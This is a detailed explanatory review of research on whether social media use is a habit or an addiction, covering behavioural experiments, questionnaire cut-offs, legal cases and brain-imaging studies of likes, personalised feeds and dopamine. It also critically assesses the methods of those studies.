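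Habit formation depends on the type of cue as well as the amount of repetition. In a four-week experiment that Anderson and Wood review, people who tied using an app to an event, such as finishing lunch, came to use it more automatically than people who relied on reminders. The reminders increased use at first but seemed to make people think about what they were doing. Push notifications increased visits among people who already had a habit, so they may be better at triggering habits than at building them.

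A habit can also cover only part of what someone does. A person may open an app and start typing automatically, then think hard about what to write. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) treat habits and goals as separate systems that interact. They analysed data on slips, which are actions people did not mean to take, and found that habitual responses come to mind whatever a person's goals are, but that people can also use these responses to pursue a goal. Opening a feed could therefore be a habit while staying on it for an hour is a choice, or the other way round.

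### Asking people

The easiest way to detect a habit is to ask people how automatic the behaviour is. A common scale asks them to rate four statements, such as "Using Facebook is something I do automatically", from 1 to 7. Anderson and Wood found that people who posted more often gave higher ratings, with correlations of 0.46 on Twitter and 0.50 on Facebook. Posting frequency therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in these ratings, although researchers often use frequency as a measure of habit when they have no questionnaire.

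The scale relies on people to report something they do without thinking, which is an obvious weakness. People might also agree with all four statements because they feel bad about their phone use.

### Do likes still matter?

Another test is whether people still respond to rewards. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, first reanalysed 1.4 million Instagram posts by 1,836 people, from the data Lindström and colleagues used. Likes shortened the gap before the next post mainly among people who posted infrequently. The difference between infrequent and frequent posters was tiny, and the comparison was partly circular, because people who post often have short gaps by definition. The data also did not record when each like arrived.

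Their Facebook study dealt with both problems. For a week, 121 people allowed a blank profile run by the researchers to see their posts. Research assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes from 8 am to 11 pm and recorded the reactions to 1,907 posts. The researchers had measured habit beforehand with a questionnaire and by asking people to count their recent posts.

The table shows how the time before the next post changed when the previous post received about eight more positive reactions (one standard deviation). I converted the estimates from a logarithmic scale.

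| Measure of habit | Posts twice a week | Posts daily |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 29% shorter | 14% longer (not significant) |
| Past frequency | 16% shorter (not significant) | 5% shorter (not significant) |

The contrast between weak and strong habits was significant on both measures. Habitual posters still cared about likes. They said feedback mattered to them at least as much as it did to others, and they predicted they would post more after getting it.

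The evidence is still fairly thin. On the frequency measure, even the infrequent posters' response was not significant on its own. When the researchers added up reactions to the previous five posts, everyone seemed to slow down after positive feedback, though few people had posted enough for a proper test.

Ordinary reward learning could also produce some of this pattern, because people who post every day already know roughly how many likes to expect. Indifference to the latest likes does not show that someone would keep posting if posting became worthless to them.

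Platform redesigns provide a different kind of evidence. Anderson and Wood report that a 2007 Facebook redesign encouraged occasional posters to post more but disrupted frequent posters, and their earlier paper describes a similar disruption after a 2008 redesign. This would be expected if frequent posters act out of habit, because a new layout removes the cues that used to trigger their posting.

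### Sharing news out of habit

If people share news automatically, they should pay less attention to whether it is true. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) tested this in four online studies with 2,476 participants. People saw 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts and chose whether to share each one. In the first study, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared, partly because they shared more headlines of every kind.

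The researchers' main claim is that habitual sharers discriminate less between true and false news. In the second study, they report that people with strong habits shared 42% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, while people with weak habits shared 13% and 3%. The difference between true and false is larger for the strong-habit group in percentage points (16 against 10), but larger for the weak-habit group as a ratio, which is the measure the researchers' statistical model uses.

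Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025), a detailed check of the second study, explains why this matters using simulated sharers, two of which are shown below. The odds of sharing are the number of headlines shared divided by the number not shared, and the last column gives the odds for true headlines divided by the odds for false ones.

| Simulated sharer | True headlines shared, of 8 | False headlines shared, of 8 | Correct decisions, of 16 | Odds ratio |
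|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong habit | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Weak habit | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2.3 |

Both make the same number of correct decisions, but the weak-habit sharer appears more discerning because they share less.

Transparent Replications found other serious problems. Most of the percentages in the second study are a model's predictions, and those for strong habits differ from participants' behaviour by 15 to 24 percentage points. The "weak habit" figures are predictions for a score of 0.87, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. One of the four habit questions was about reading news instead of sharing it, and the researchers did not screen out careless respondents. Ceylan and colleagues reply that the predictions barely change at a score of 1, that the results hold without the faulty question, and that they have since replicated the results with attention checks. Transparent Replications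 accepts that the findings could be true but considers the evidence inadequate.

Participants in the second study shared fewer false headlines if they had first rated the headlines' accuracy, and the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on habit. The exercise may have helped everyone equally, so this study also does not support the claim that thinking about accuracy fails to deter habitual sharers.

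The fourth study has fewer of these problems and is the only one that tried to create a habit. Over 80 trials, one group earned points for sharing true headlines and withholding false ones, another for doing the reverse, and a third earned nothing. Everyone then judged 16 new headlines without rewards.

| Training | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
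| Points for accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| Points for misinformation | 54% | 33% |
| No points | 40% | 24% |

The training still affected sharing after the points stopped. People rewarded for accuracy shared more true headlines than the untrained group, but not fewer false ones. It is less clear that this was habit, because participants may have worked out during training what kind of sharing the researchers wanted and kept doing it for another 16 headlines. The researchers removed the reward but did not test whether people would continue once they no longer valued the reward.

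### The devaluation test

A devaluation test distinguishes a habit from a choice. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing. A rat that presses to get the food will press less, while one that presses out of habit will carry on.

Experimenters withhold the food during the test so that the rat can't learn from each press that the food is no longer worth having. As a result, the test shows whether the rat is planning, but it can't distinguish Chloe's habit from Ana's trial-and-error learning.

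People often pass devaluation tests in the laboratory even after a lot of practice. Anderson and Wood acknowledge this and suggest that an experiment makes people concentrate on their current goals, whereas habits appear when people are tired, stressed or short of time. They consider everyday behaviour more informative. In one experiment they review, people read a persuasive message about the health risks of sugar and then chose a drink for a taste test. Those who habitually drank sugary drinks still chose them, while the others avoided them. In another study, students with a strong habit of watching television news in a particular place watched about the same amount whether or not they intended to.

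In a study of online fraud, habitual Facebook users were more likely than others to accept a friend request from a fake profile and, two weeks later, to give it personal information. This was true even of habitual users who were very concerned about privacy. These examples suggest that cues can override intentions, but none of them tests whether people keep scrolling through a feed they no longer value.

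### What addiction adds

Most habits are harmless, and many are useful. Addiction usually also involves craving, repeated failure to cut down, and continued use despite serious harm. According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated drug use makes the brain respond more strongly to cues linked to the drug, so the person wants the drug more but likes it the same or less.

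Habit and addiction can overlap. Some theories describe addiction as a progression from choice to habit to compulsion, where compulsion means continuing whatever the consequences. Evidence that someone has a habit therefore doesn't rule out addiction.

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, recognises social media addiction as a disorder, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires adapted from substance addiction. The most widely used, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has one question for each of six symptoms that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed as common to all addictions:

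- salience, or thinking about it a great deal
- mood modification, or using it to feel better
- tolerance, or needing more for the same effect
- withdrawal, or feeling bad without it
- conflict with work, study or relationships
- relapse after trying to cut down

People answer each question from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals range from 6 to 30. Some of these symptoms are weaker signs of addiction when the activity is talking to friends. Someone who often thinks about their group chat and opens it to cheer themselves up will score highly on two of the six questions without being harmed.

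### How common is it?

Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the cut-off score. Suppose scores on the Bergen scale follow a bell curve with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 5. A cut-off of 19 would classify about 16% of people as addicted, and a cut-off of 24 only about 2%. The estimates also depend on whether the rule uses the total score or the number of severe symptoms. A person who answers 5 to three questions and 1 to the others scores 18, below both cut-offs, but would count as addicted under a rule that required three severe symptoms.

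Researchers also use different scales. Messedi, Kolsi and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and psychosocial profile of instagram addiction among Tunisian doctors*, surveyed 106 doctors and counted scores above 37 on an Instagram scale as addiction. A YouGov survey of 2,033 people in Germany, described by the science news service idw, sorted respondents by Bergen score into groupings from an earlier study. Percentages from surveys like these aren't directly comparable.

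People's own sense of being addicted can differ from their scores on symptom scales. In 2025 Anderson and Wood published two studies of 1,204 US adults, the first using a roughly representative sample of 380 Instagram users (summarised in Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction*, 2025). About 18% of users felt addicted, but only 2% reported enough symptoms on an Instagram version of the Bergen scale to be at risk, according to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds*. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the true share is probably smaller still, because a professional would not diagnose everyone at risk.

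Anderson and Wood conclude that most of these users have a habit and mistake it for an addiction. This mistake may harm them. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports their finding that thinking of heavy use as addiction makes self-control harder and increases guilt. If the problem is a habit, a practical remedy is to change its cues, for example by muting the phone.

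The word "overestimate" is accurate only if the scale is right and the users are wrong. The scale's cut-off is partly a matter of convention, so the study firmly establishes only that two kinds of self-report disagree. It also covered only adults, so it can't show how common addiction is among teenagers.

### The case for calling it addiction

Some clinical researchers think the addiction framework fits a minority of users. Moretta and Wegmann propose diagnostic criteria in *Toward the classification of social media use disorder*. A formal definition could reduce disagreement over cut-offs and help people with severe problems get treatment. The disorder could exist even though current diagnostic manuals don't include it.

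An older review, *Social Networking Sites and Addiction*, argues that addiction-related problems extend beyond Facebook. It cites evidence that people are less likely to report symptoms when using Twitter than when using Instagram, and suggests that the rewards of sharing photos may explain the difference. That would fit the idea that platform design matters, but the two platforms also attract different users.

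The best argument for taking the questionnaires seriously is that their scores predict other problems. Gunschera and colleagues, who criticise the addiction framework, acknowledge that self-reported addictive use predicts poor mental health better than time spent does. One study they cite followed young people in the United States and linked addictive screen use with suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Time spent can't distinguish a person who uses an app for three hours a day because they enjoy it from one who does so because they keep failing to stop.

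However, the questionnaires' predictive power doesn't establish what they measure. Someone who is already anxious may use social media to feel better and find it hard to stop, so their score would partly reflect the anxiety. The scales could therefore identify people who need help even if addiction isn't the cause of their problems.

### Working for TikTok

Gunschera and colleagues looked for three signs of addiction in behaviour rather than in questionnaire answers: unusually strong wanting, wanting that exceeds liking, and continued effort for a reward that has lost value. Participants did a clicking task to earn time on TikTok. Each offer paired an amount of effort with 2 to 5 points, and more points supposedly earned more time. The easiest offers required clicking at 30% of the person's top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest at 90% for 17 seconds. Participants who refused an offer received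 1 point and waited as long as the clicking would have taken.

The researchers used a model to separate general willingness to work from sensitivity to effort and to points:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(bias + value of the offer))

Here the value of an offer rises with the points and falls with the effort. If an offer has a value of 0, a person with a bias of 0 accepts it half the time and a person with a bias of 1 accepts it 73% of the time. The researchers used this bias to measure wanting. They measured liking by asking people how pleasant the app was while they were using it.

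In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 worked for access to TikTok in one session and Netflix in another, about a week apart. Wanting was similar for both, with an estimated difference of 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.28). The data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. But participants liked TikTok less than Netflix while using them.

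The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok than for Netflix, as the incentive-sensitisation theory predicts. The theory attributes such a gap to stronger wanting, but participants wanted the two about equally and liked TikTok less. They may have enjoyed Netflix more because they picked a programme themselves and had to stay with it, whereas they had not chosen what was in the TikTok feed.

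The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. After trying each version for 90 seconds, everyone worked for normal TikTok in one block and for a grey, silent version in another.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Liking, grey and silent against normal | Fell by 0.97 standard deviations |
| Wanting, grey and silent against normal | No detectable change (−0.005, interval −0.13 to 0.12) |
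| Wanting, addicted against control group | No clear difference, but the interval included gaps of up to 0.4 |
| Loss of wanting after devaluation, addicted against control group | If anything, larger in the addicted group |

None of the three signs was related to scores on the Bergen scale in either experiment. But the people who felt addicted enjoyed normal TikTok more than the control group did, and their enjoyment fell further when the app lost its colour and sound. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that these users may be unusually sensitive to the rewards of social media, whereas the addiction theory predicts strong wanting without much pleasure.

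### Why did wanting not fall?

Across the whole sample, people found the grey, silent feed much less pleasant but worked just as hard for it. Taken literally, this is insensitivity to devaluation, one of the signs of addiction, yet it appeared both in people who felt addicted and in people who did not.

Gunschera and colleagues rule out a failed manipulation because liking fell so sharply. They base their conclusion on a comparison between groups, which found that people who felt addicted were no less sensitive to devaluation than the others. This is a reasonable test of whether insensitivity explains feelings of addiction, but it doesn't explain why wanting did not fall in any group.

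People's motivation to use TikTok may not depend on how pleasant it is, or the task may have measured something else. Because refusing an offer meant sitting and waiting, people may have clicked to pass the time or because they liked collecting points. They accepted more offers when the points were higher and the effort was lower, but someone playing for the points would do the same.

If the second explanation is right, the other results become less informative. A measure that does not respond to a large fall in liking might also miss a real increase in wanting, or a difference in wanting between TikTok and Netflix. Earlier work cited in the study links similar effort tasks to motivation and dopamine, which supports the method in general. A useful check would be to offer a reward that hardly anyone wants and see whether the measure falls.

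The task is also a poor test of habit. Chloe is in the habit of opening an app when she sits down on the bus, not of clicking a mouse at 70% of her top speed. Even if her TikTok use were completely automatic, the experiment would lack the cues that trigger it.

The experiment might also provide little evidence about the most severe cases because of its choice of participants. If the ratio that Anderson and Wood found on Instagram applied here, at most one in nine people who felt addicted, or about 14 of the 122, would have had enough symptoms to be at risk. The lack of any relationship with Bergen scores makes this less of a concern, but a study of people seeking treatment would be more convincing.

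The experiments are good evidence against the claim that TikTok makes most of its users behave like people addicted to drugs, but weaker evidence that no one is addicted. Gunschera and colleagues did not test reactions to cues or the ability to resist an impulse, which both matter in theories of addiction. A brain-imaging study, *Testing dopaminergic markers of problematic social media use* (2026), also found no overall link between problematic use and the dopamine marker it measured.

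### Addictive design in court

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube over the design of their platforms. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and it issued preliminary findings on Meta in July 2026.

A civil jury in the United States decides whether a company is legally responsible for harm to a particular plaintiff, usually by asking whether the claim is more likely true than not. The jury may see internal documents and hear testimony that researchers can't obtain, so its verdict can be evidence of what a company knew. But the jury does not estimate how many users are addicted or what happens to the average user, and a design can seriously harm one person even if most people use it without difficulty.

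The Commission's question is broader because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks from their services, including risks to people's wellbeing. A company can therefore break the law by failing to deal with a risk, even if nobody has shown how much harm resulted. The company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

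"Addictive" has a looser meaning in these cases than in the experiments. A lawyer or regulator may use it for features that make an app hard to put down, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, whereas Gunschera and colleagues looked for specific changes in motivation. Their results don't contradict the verdict, because a company could be liable for encouraging compulsive use that works differently from drug addiction. The verdict is not evidence that feeds affect the brain as drugs do. It also can't show how much each feature contributed, because users encounter autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised ranking together.

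## What do brain studies show about feeds and reward?

None of the brain-scanning methods that researchers have used on social media users can detect the "dopamine hit" that people often say they get from a like or a good video. Dopamine neurons fire in bursts that last a fraction of a second, and the scans measure something slower or less direct.

| Method | What it measures | What it can't show |
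|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen, every second or two | Which chemicals the neurons released |
| PET | Dopamine production, release or receptors, depending on the radioactive tracer | The response to a single post |
| Neuromelanin MRI | A pigment that builds up in dopamine neurons | Changes from one moment to the next |
| Spectroscopy | The average concentration of chemicals such as glutamate in a region | Brief bursts of dopamine |
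| Structural MRI | The size and shape of brain regions | What those regions are doing |

Most of the studies use functional MRI, which detects the rise in oxygen-rich blood that follows brain activity by a few seconds. The results are always comparisons, so "the region was active" means its signal was stronger in one condition than in another.

PET comes closest to measuring dopamine itself, but its measures aren't interchangeable. *Dopamine Synthesis Capacity is Associated with D2/3 Receptor Binding* (Berry, Shah and colleagues, 2017) compared three of them in 40 healthy adults. People's capacity to make dopamine was related to binding at their D2/3 dopamine receptors but not to how much dopamine they released. So a finding that heavy users of an app make less dopamine would not show that they release less when they open it.

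### Likes and praise

Research on feedback has concentrated on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that receives dopamine from the midbrain and responds to rewards such as food and money. It is part of a larger region called the ventral striatum. Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, tested whether the nucleus accumbens' response to praise was related to Facebook use. They interviewed 31 Facebook users on camera and told them, falsely, that ten strangers would watch the recording and pick words to describe them. About three weeks later, participants lay in a scanner and saw words such as "honest" and "cheerful" under their own photo or someone else's. They also won small sums of money in a separate card game.

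More positive words might affect the brain no matter whom they describe, so the researchers subtracted that effect. Suppose the signal is 9 for a very positive word about oneself and 5 for a mildly positive one, and the corresponding signals for words about the other person are 6 and 4. The response specific to praise of oneself is then (9 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 2.

People with a larger response of this kind in the left accumbens scored higher on a questionnaire about Facebook use, with a correlation of 0.40. In the right accumbens the correlation was 0.11 and not significant. The response to money was unrelated to Facebook scores on both sides. The result depended on the subtraction, because the researchers found no significant relationship when they looked only at words about the participants themselves.

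Meshi and colleagues write that the brain response "predicts" Facebook use, but only in the statistical sense, because participants filled in the questionnaire before the scan. Heavy Facebook use could equally have made people more responsive to praise. The questionnaire also covers attachment to the site, such as whether someone would be sorry if it shut down.

For *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, Sherman, Payton and Hernandez (2016) scanned the brains of 34 teenagers as they looked through 148 photos in an imitation of Instagram. Two of the teenagers' scans were unusable. The researchers made up the like counts, and showed each photo from other people with many likes to half of the participants and with few to the other half, so differences between the photos can't explain the results. They also divided each teenager's own photos at random between high and low counts.

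When teenagers saw their own photos, the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly on both sides of the brain if the photos had many likes rather than few. For other people's ordinary photos, the effect appeared only on the left. For photos of risky behaviour, such as smoking cannabis, likes made no difference to the accumbens response. This is good evidence that a like count changes how the brain responds to a photo. Some of the change may reflect attention, since many likes also increased activity in visual areas for participants' own photos and other people's ordinary ones, perhaps because the teenagers looked at popular photos more carefully.

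The experiment does not show that the accumbens was signalling a prediction error, because the researchers did not measure or vary how many likes the teenagers expected. They also did not test whether the accumbens response led anyone to post more.

*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies Investigating Social Networking* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2023) covers 28 papers on social media and the brain. It reports that university students responded to likes on their own photos much as the teenagers did, and that giving a like also activated the ventral striatum. But in another study, 92 adolescents and young adults received comments on their opinions in an imitation of Facebook, and their brain responses were unrelated to how much they used social media in real life.

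### Personalised videos

Likes come from other people, so these experiments show little about what a recommender does. Su and colleagues (2021), whose study Wadsley and Ihssen describe, tested recommendations more directly by showing 30 TikTok users six videos that TikTok had recommended to their own accounts and six that it recommends to new users. The participants had not seen any of the videos before.

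| Region | Personalised videos | Generic videos |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral tegmental area (midbrain, rich in dopamine neurons) | More active | No increase |
| Substantia nigra (midbrain, rich in dopamine neurons) | More active | More active |
| Nucleus accumbens | Slightly less active (not significant) | Slightly less active (not significant) |

Personalised videos also raised activity in the default mode network, a set of regions involved in thinking about oneself and in mind wandering.

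The result in the ventral tegmental area fits the idea that better recommendations are more rewarding, but it has other explanations. A football fan will probably see football in one set of videos and a mixture of subjects in the other, so the two sets differ in familiarity and relevance as well as in how rewarding they are. The ventral tegmental area also contains neurons that do not release dopamine, and functional MRI can't separate their activity from that of dopamine neurons. The accumbens, which responded to likes, did not respond to either kind of video, which would be unexpected if feeds simply "activate the reward system".

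A later study, mostly in rodents, gives a clearer picture of the circuit. In *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues let mice press a lever to stimulate neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Half of the mice averaged at least one press every 1.5 seconds for half an hour. Stimulating the pathways between this area and part of the thalamus, a relay region in the middle of the brain, also activated dopamine neurons. Inhibiting those neurons made the mice press less.

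Yang and colleagues then scanned people watching "reinforcing video clips" and found that the same two regions were active together. The researchers had shown causation in the mice by switching parts of the circuit on and off. In people they could only observe activity, which does not show that the videos drove dopamine neurons through this circuit.

*Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds* (Setionago, 2026) describes the most recent study, an experiment on self-control led by Tiantian Hong of Zhejiang University. The researchers tested 66 young adults and analysed data from 56. Participants watched short videos for two six-minute periods and could skip at any time. The researchers counted a video as liked if the participant watched it to the end and as disliked if they skipped it before halfway.

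During liked videos, activity fell below baseline in two brain regions that help people monitor and control what they do. During disliked videos, it fell in only one. The fall was smaller in people who had more glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons, in one of these regions. The researchers measured glutamate at rest before the videos began, so the result does not show that videos change glutamate levels.

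"Shuts down" is too strong for a fall below baseline. The way the researchers classified videos also complicates the comparison, because skipping a video requires noticing boredom, deciding to move on and pressing a button. That would engage control regions more than letting a video run, even if both videos were equally enjoyable. A lapse in people's attention to what they were doing could also have led them to let some videos run, rather than the videos causing the lapse. A good film or novel might produce the same fall, but the experiment did not include either.

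Su is a co-author of all three of these studies, so it would be useful for an unconnected laboratory to repeat them.

### What does an active region reveal?

Sherman and colleagues' experiment was reported to the public as showing that likes activate the same brain circuits as eating chocolate and winning money, a description repeated in Next Big Idea Club's *New Study Shows What Social Media Really Does to Teens’ Brains*. Concluding from this that likes feel like chocolate, or that teenagers crave them, is reverse inference, which means working out a person's mental state from the brain region that is active.

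A well-known 2011 New York Times article, "You Love Your iPhone. Literally", based its claim on activity in the insula, a brain region. In a letter signed by 44 other neuroscientists, Poldrack objected that a brain region rarely corresponds to one mental state, and that studies of decision-making link the insula more often with negative emotions than positive ones.

How much an active region reveals depends on how often it is active without the mental state in question, and on how likely that state was to begin with:

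P(state, given activity) = P(activity, given state) × P(state) / P(activity)

Meshi and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,351 publications which found that if the accumbens is active during a task, there is a 90% chance that the task involves reward. That chance depends on how common reward tasks are. For example, if the accumbens is active in 45% of reward tasks and 5% of other tasks, the chance is 90% when half of all tasks involve reward, but 50% when only a tenth do.

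It is reasonable to infer reward from accumbens activity in response to likes, because there was already good reason to think that people value them. Inferring addiction is much less reasonable. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 users are addicted, and the accumbens responds to likes in 90% of addicted users and 80% of the others, then it responds in 45 addicted users and 760 others. Only 5.6% of the people who show the response are addicted, compared with 5% of all users.

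Wadsley and Ihssen describe a study of 20 Facebook users in which those with higher addiction scores had a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they reacted to Facebook images. Drug addiction usually also involves weaker activity in the brain regions that inhibit actions, but the researchers did not find this in the Facebook users.

### Do feeds rewire the brain?

All learning changes the brain, even learning a new bus route, so feeds "rewire" it in a trivial sense. People who say feeds rewire the brain usually mean that they cause lasting harm, not just ordinary learning.

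Much of the evidence that Wadsley and Ihssen review comes from structural brain scans. In several of these studies, heavier or more problematic users had less grey matter in regions involved in reward. The reviewers find one study the most convincing because it tracked 62 people's Facebook use with an app for five weeks instead of relying on self-reports. In that study, heavier users had a smaller nucleus accumbens, one of those regions.

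Other findings conflict. Higher addiction scores were associated with less grey matter in one part of the anterior cingulate cortex among 61 WeChat users, but with more in a neighbouring part among 20 Facebook users. One study found a smaller orbitofrontal cortex in problematic smartphone users. Another, cited in the opinion paper *Is Social Media Use a Blessing or Cure for Motor Function*, found a larger one in people who watched a lot of short videos. The opinion paper attributes such differences to excessive use.

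Scans from a single day can't show that a region has shrunk, because they don't show how big it was before. People with a smaller accumbens may be more drawn to Facebook, or something else, such as depression, may be related to both accumbens size and Facebook use. A smaller region also isn't necessarily damaged.

Repeated scans are more informative than single ones. *Longitudinal associations between social media use, mental well-being and structural brain development* followed 187 young people with three yearly scans. Parts of the cortex thinned faster in heavy users, but Wadsley and Ihssen note that the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of regions they had tested.

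The study that people cite most often as evidence that social media rewires the brain measured brain activity, not structure. In *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media With Longitudinal Functional Brain Development*, Maza, Fox and colleagues (2023) followed 169 pupils from three schools in rural North Carolina for three years. The pupils reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, according to MDedge's *Compulsively checking social media linked with altered brain patterns in teens*. The researchers scanned the pupils' brains while they anticipated social feedback.

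At age 12, habitual checkers responded less to the prospect of feedback than other pupils. Over the three years, their responses grew in areas including the ventral striatum and the amygdala, while the other pupils' responses declined.

Shannon, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*, liken this growing sensitivity to what happens in substance addiction. The researchers' own university centre, the Winston Center, is more cautious in *The brains of teens who frequently check social media become increasingly sensitive*, calling the change "not necessarily good or bad" because it could encourage compulsive checking but could also help teenagers handle an increasingly online social life. The scans can't show which reading is right. They also can't show that checking caused the change, because the two groups already differed at the first scan and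 may have been developing differently for other reasons, such as earlier puberty or different friendships.

A much larger study, *Impact of digital screen media activity on functional brain organization* (Miller, Mills and colleagues, 2023), used two years of data on more than 4,000 American children aged 9 to 12. Patterns of screen use were related to how activity in different brain regions fluctuated together, but no effect exceeded the size the researchers had decided in advance would matter. They conclude that the results do not support the idea of "screens changing brains" in a consistent or lasting way. The study covered all kinds of screen use and relied on self-reports, so it could have missed an effect specific to personalised feeds.

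*Screen Media Use Affects Subcortical Structures, Resting-State Functional Connectivity, and Mental Health* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same project and did report links between types of screen use and brain volume. With thousands of children, even very weak relationships can be statistically significant, so researchers can reach different conclusions from the same project depending on what they measure and how large an effect they require. The word "Affects" in the title overstates the evidence, because nobody assigned the children to different amounts of screen use.

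Only one of the studies that Wadsley and Ihssen review deliberately changed people's social media use for weeks. Researchers asked 19 men who were light users to spend two hours a day on social media for four weeks. Afterwards, the connections between the men's brain regions looked more like those of 30 heavy users. The extra use may have caused this change, but the study had no comparison group of light users who carried on as before. Some of the original difference between the light and heavy users was probably due to chance, and that part would tend to shrink at a second scan even if the men hadn't changed their use.

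### Is the reward system sensitised or blunted?

Researchers who expect feeds to harm the reward system predict different changes. If feeds make people more sensitive to rewards, the brain's response should grow, as it did in habitual checkers. The response should weaken if people instead need ever stronger rewards to get the same effect.

A preprint, *Social media and smartphone use are associated with blunted striatal reward response*, reports the second pattern. Twenty-nine adolescents aged 13 to 15 played a gambling game in a scanner, and the researchers used a learning model to estimate the prediction error on each trial. The striatum responded less to these errors in adolescents who used social media more, and TikTok use accounted for much of the relationship. This is the only functional MRI study described here that modelled prediction errors, but the errors were about gambling rather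 than anything in a feed.

A stronger response to expected social feedback and a weaker one to gambling wins could both be real. But if researchers count either result as a sign of harm, almost any difference between light and heavy users will seem to be evidence of harm. They can avoid this by stating in advance which response they expect to change and in which direction.

Studies of dopamine chemistry are just as inconclusive. Shannon, Montgomery and colleagues scanned 72 young adults, half of whom had a close relative with a psychotic disorder (*Testing dopaminergic markers of problematic social media use using neuromelanin-sensitive MRI*, 2026). They expected people with higher scores on the Bergen addiction scale to have a weaker neuromelanin signal, but found no significant overall relationship (p = 0.65).

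This counts against a strong link, but 72 people are too few to rule out a weak one. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.33 and is more likely to miss smaller ones. Because the pigment accumulates over years, the method could also miss short-lived changes.

Westbrook, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal dopamine synthesis capacity reflects smartphone social activity*, scanned 22 healthy adults with PET and logged their phone use for about a month. People who made a larger share of their taps in social apps had a lower capacity to make dopamine in the putamen, a part of the striatum. The researchers found no reliable link between this capacity and total phone use. Their examples of social apps are chat and messenger apps, so the finding may have little to do with ranked feeds.

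### Small samples and self-selection

Westbrook and colleagues say that larger studies need to repeat their result. In similar research, small studies had reported correlations of 0.6 or more between the capacity to make dopamine and traits such as working memory and impulsivity, but *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity and working memory capacity* reports no significant correlations in a test of 94 people.

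In small studies, only large estimates reach significance, so the significant results tend to be exaggerated. With 29 people, a correlation has to be about 0.37 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.1, such a study will usually find nothing significant, and any significant correlation it finds in the right direction will be more than three times the true value. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published correlations will be too large on average.

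The 28 papers that Wadsley and Ihssen review also provide less evidence than 28 independent studies would, because they draw on at most 21 separate samples. Three of the papers use the same 20 Facebook users, and another three use the same teenage Instagram users.

Larger samples would not solve self-selection, because people choose how much they use social media, and their brains may have differed before they chose. Some researchers treat the brain's response to reward as an existing difference that might explain why social media affects people differently, rather than as an effect of using it. In *Neural Reactivity to Social Reward Moderates the Association Between Social Media Use*, Politte-Corn, Pegg and colleagues (2024) used electrodes on the scalp to measure how strongly the brains of 14- to 17-year-olds responded when other players accepted them in a game. They then texted the participants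 seven times a day for a week to ask what they were doing and how they felt. Social media use was associated with a less positive mood among adolescents whose brains responded weakly to acceptance, but not among those whose brains responded strongly.

Wadsley and Ihssen conclude that it is premature to describe problematic use as a disease process like drug addiction, mainly because so few studies follow people over time.

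### Linking a ranking to a learning signal

A study could test much more directly whether a change in ranking affects how people learn from a feed. It would first have to separate the effect of personalisation from the effects of the videos themselves. Researchers could pair someone who likes cooking with someone who likes football and show both sets of recommendations to each person. Every video would then be personalised for one viewer but not the other, so differences in brightness, length or quality would cancel out across pairs.

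The study would also have to measure expectations. Participants could see a preview of each video and rate how much they expected to enjoy it, then rate how much they did enjoy it after watching. The researchers would sometimes follow a promising preview with a dull video, or an unpromising preview with a good one. A brain region that signals prediction errors would then respond differently from one that responds only to good videos.

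| Expected | Received | Prediction error | Region that signals errors | Region that responds to good videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +4 | Strong response | Strong response |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | No change | Strong response |
| 6 | 2 | −4 | Drop | Weak response |

Su and colleagues' comparison can't separate these possibilities, because personalised videos could be better than generic ones, more surprising, or both. Ratings are also an imperfect measure, since enjoyment is not the same as reward in learning theory. The researchers could check the ratings against behaviour, for example by testing whether a better-than-expected video makes someone more likely to choose the same kind of preview again.

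To study the ranking itself, the researchers would randomly assign people to use the old or new ranking on their own phones for several weeks and scan them before and after. They would test whether the new ranking changed the prediction errors, and whether people with larger positive errors returned to the app sooner. They would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, far more than most of these imaging studies include. They would need fewer if everyone used both rankings in a random order.

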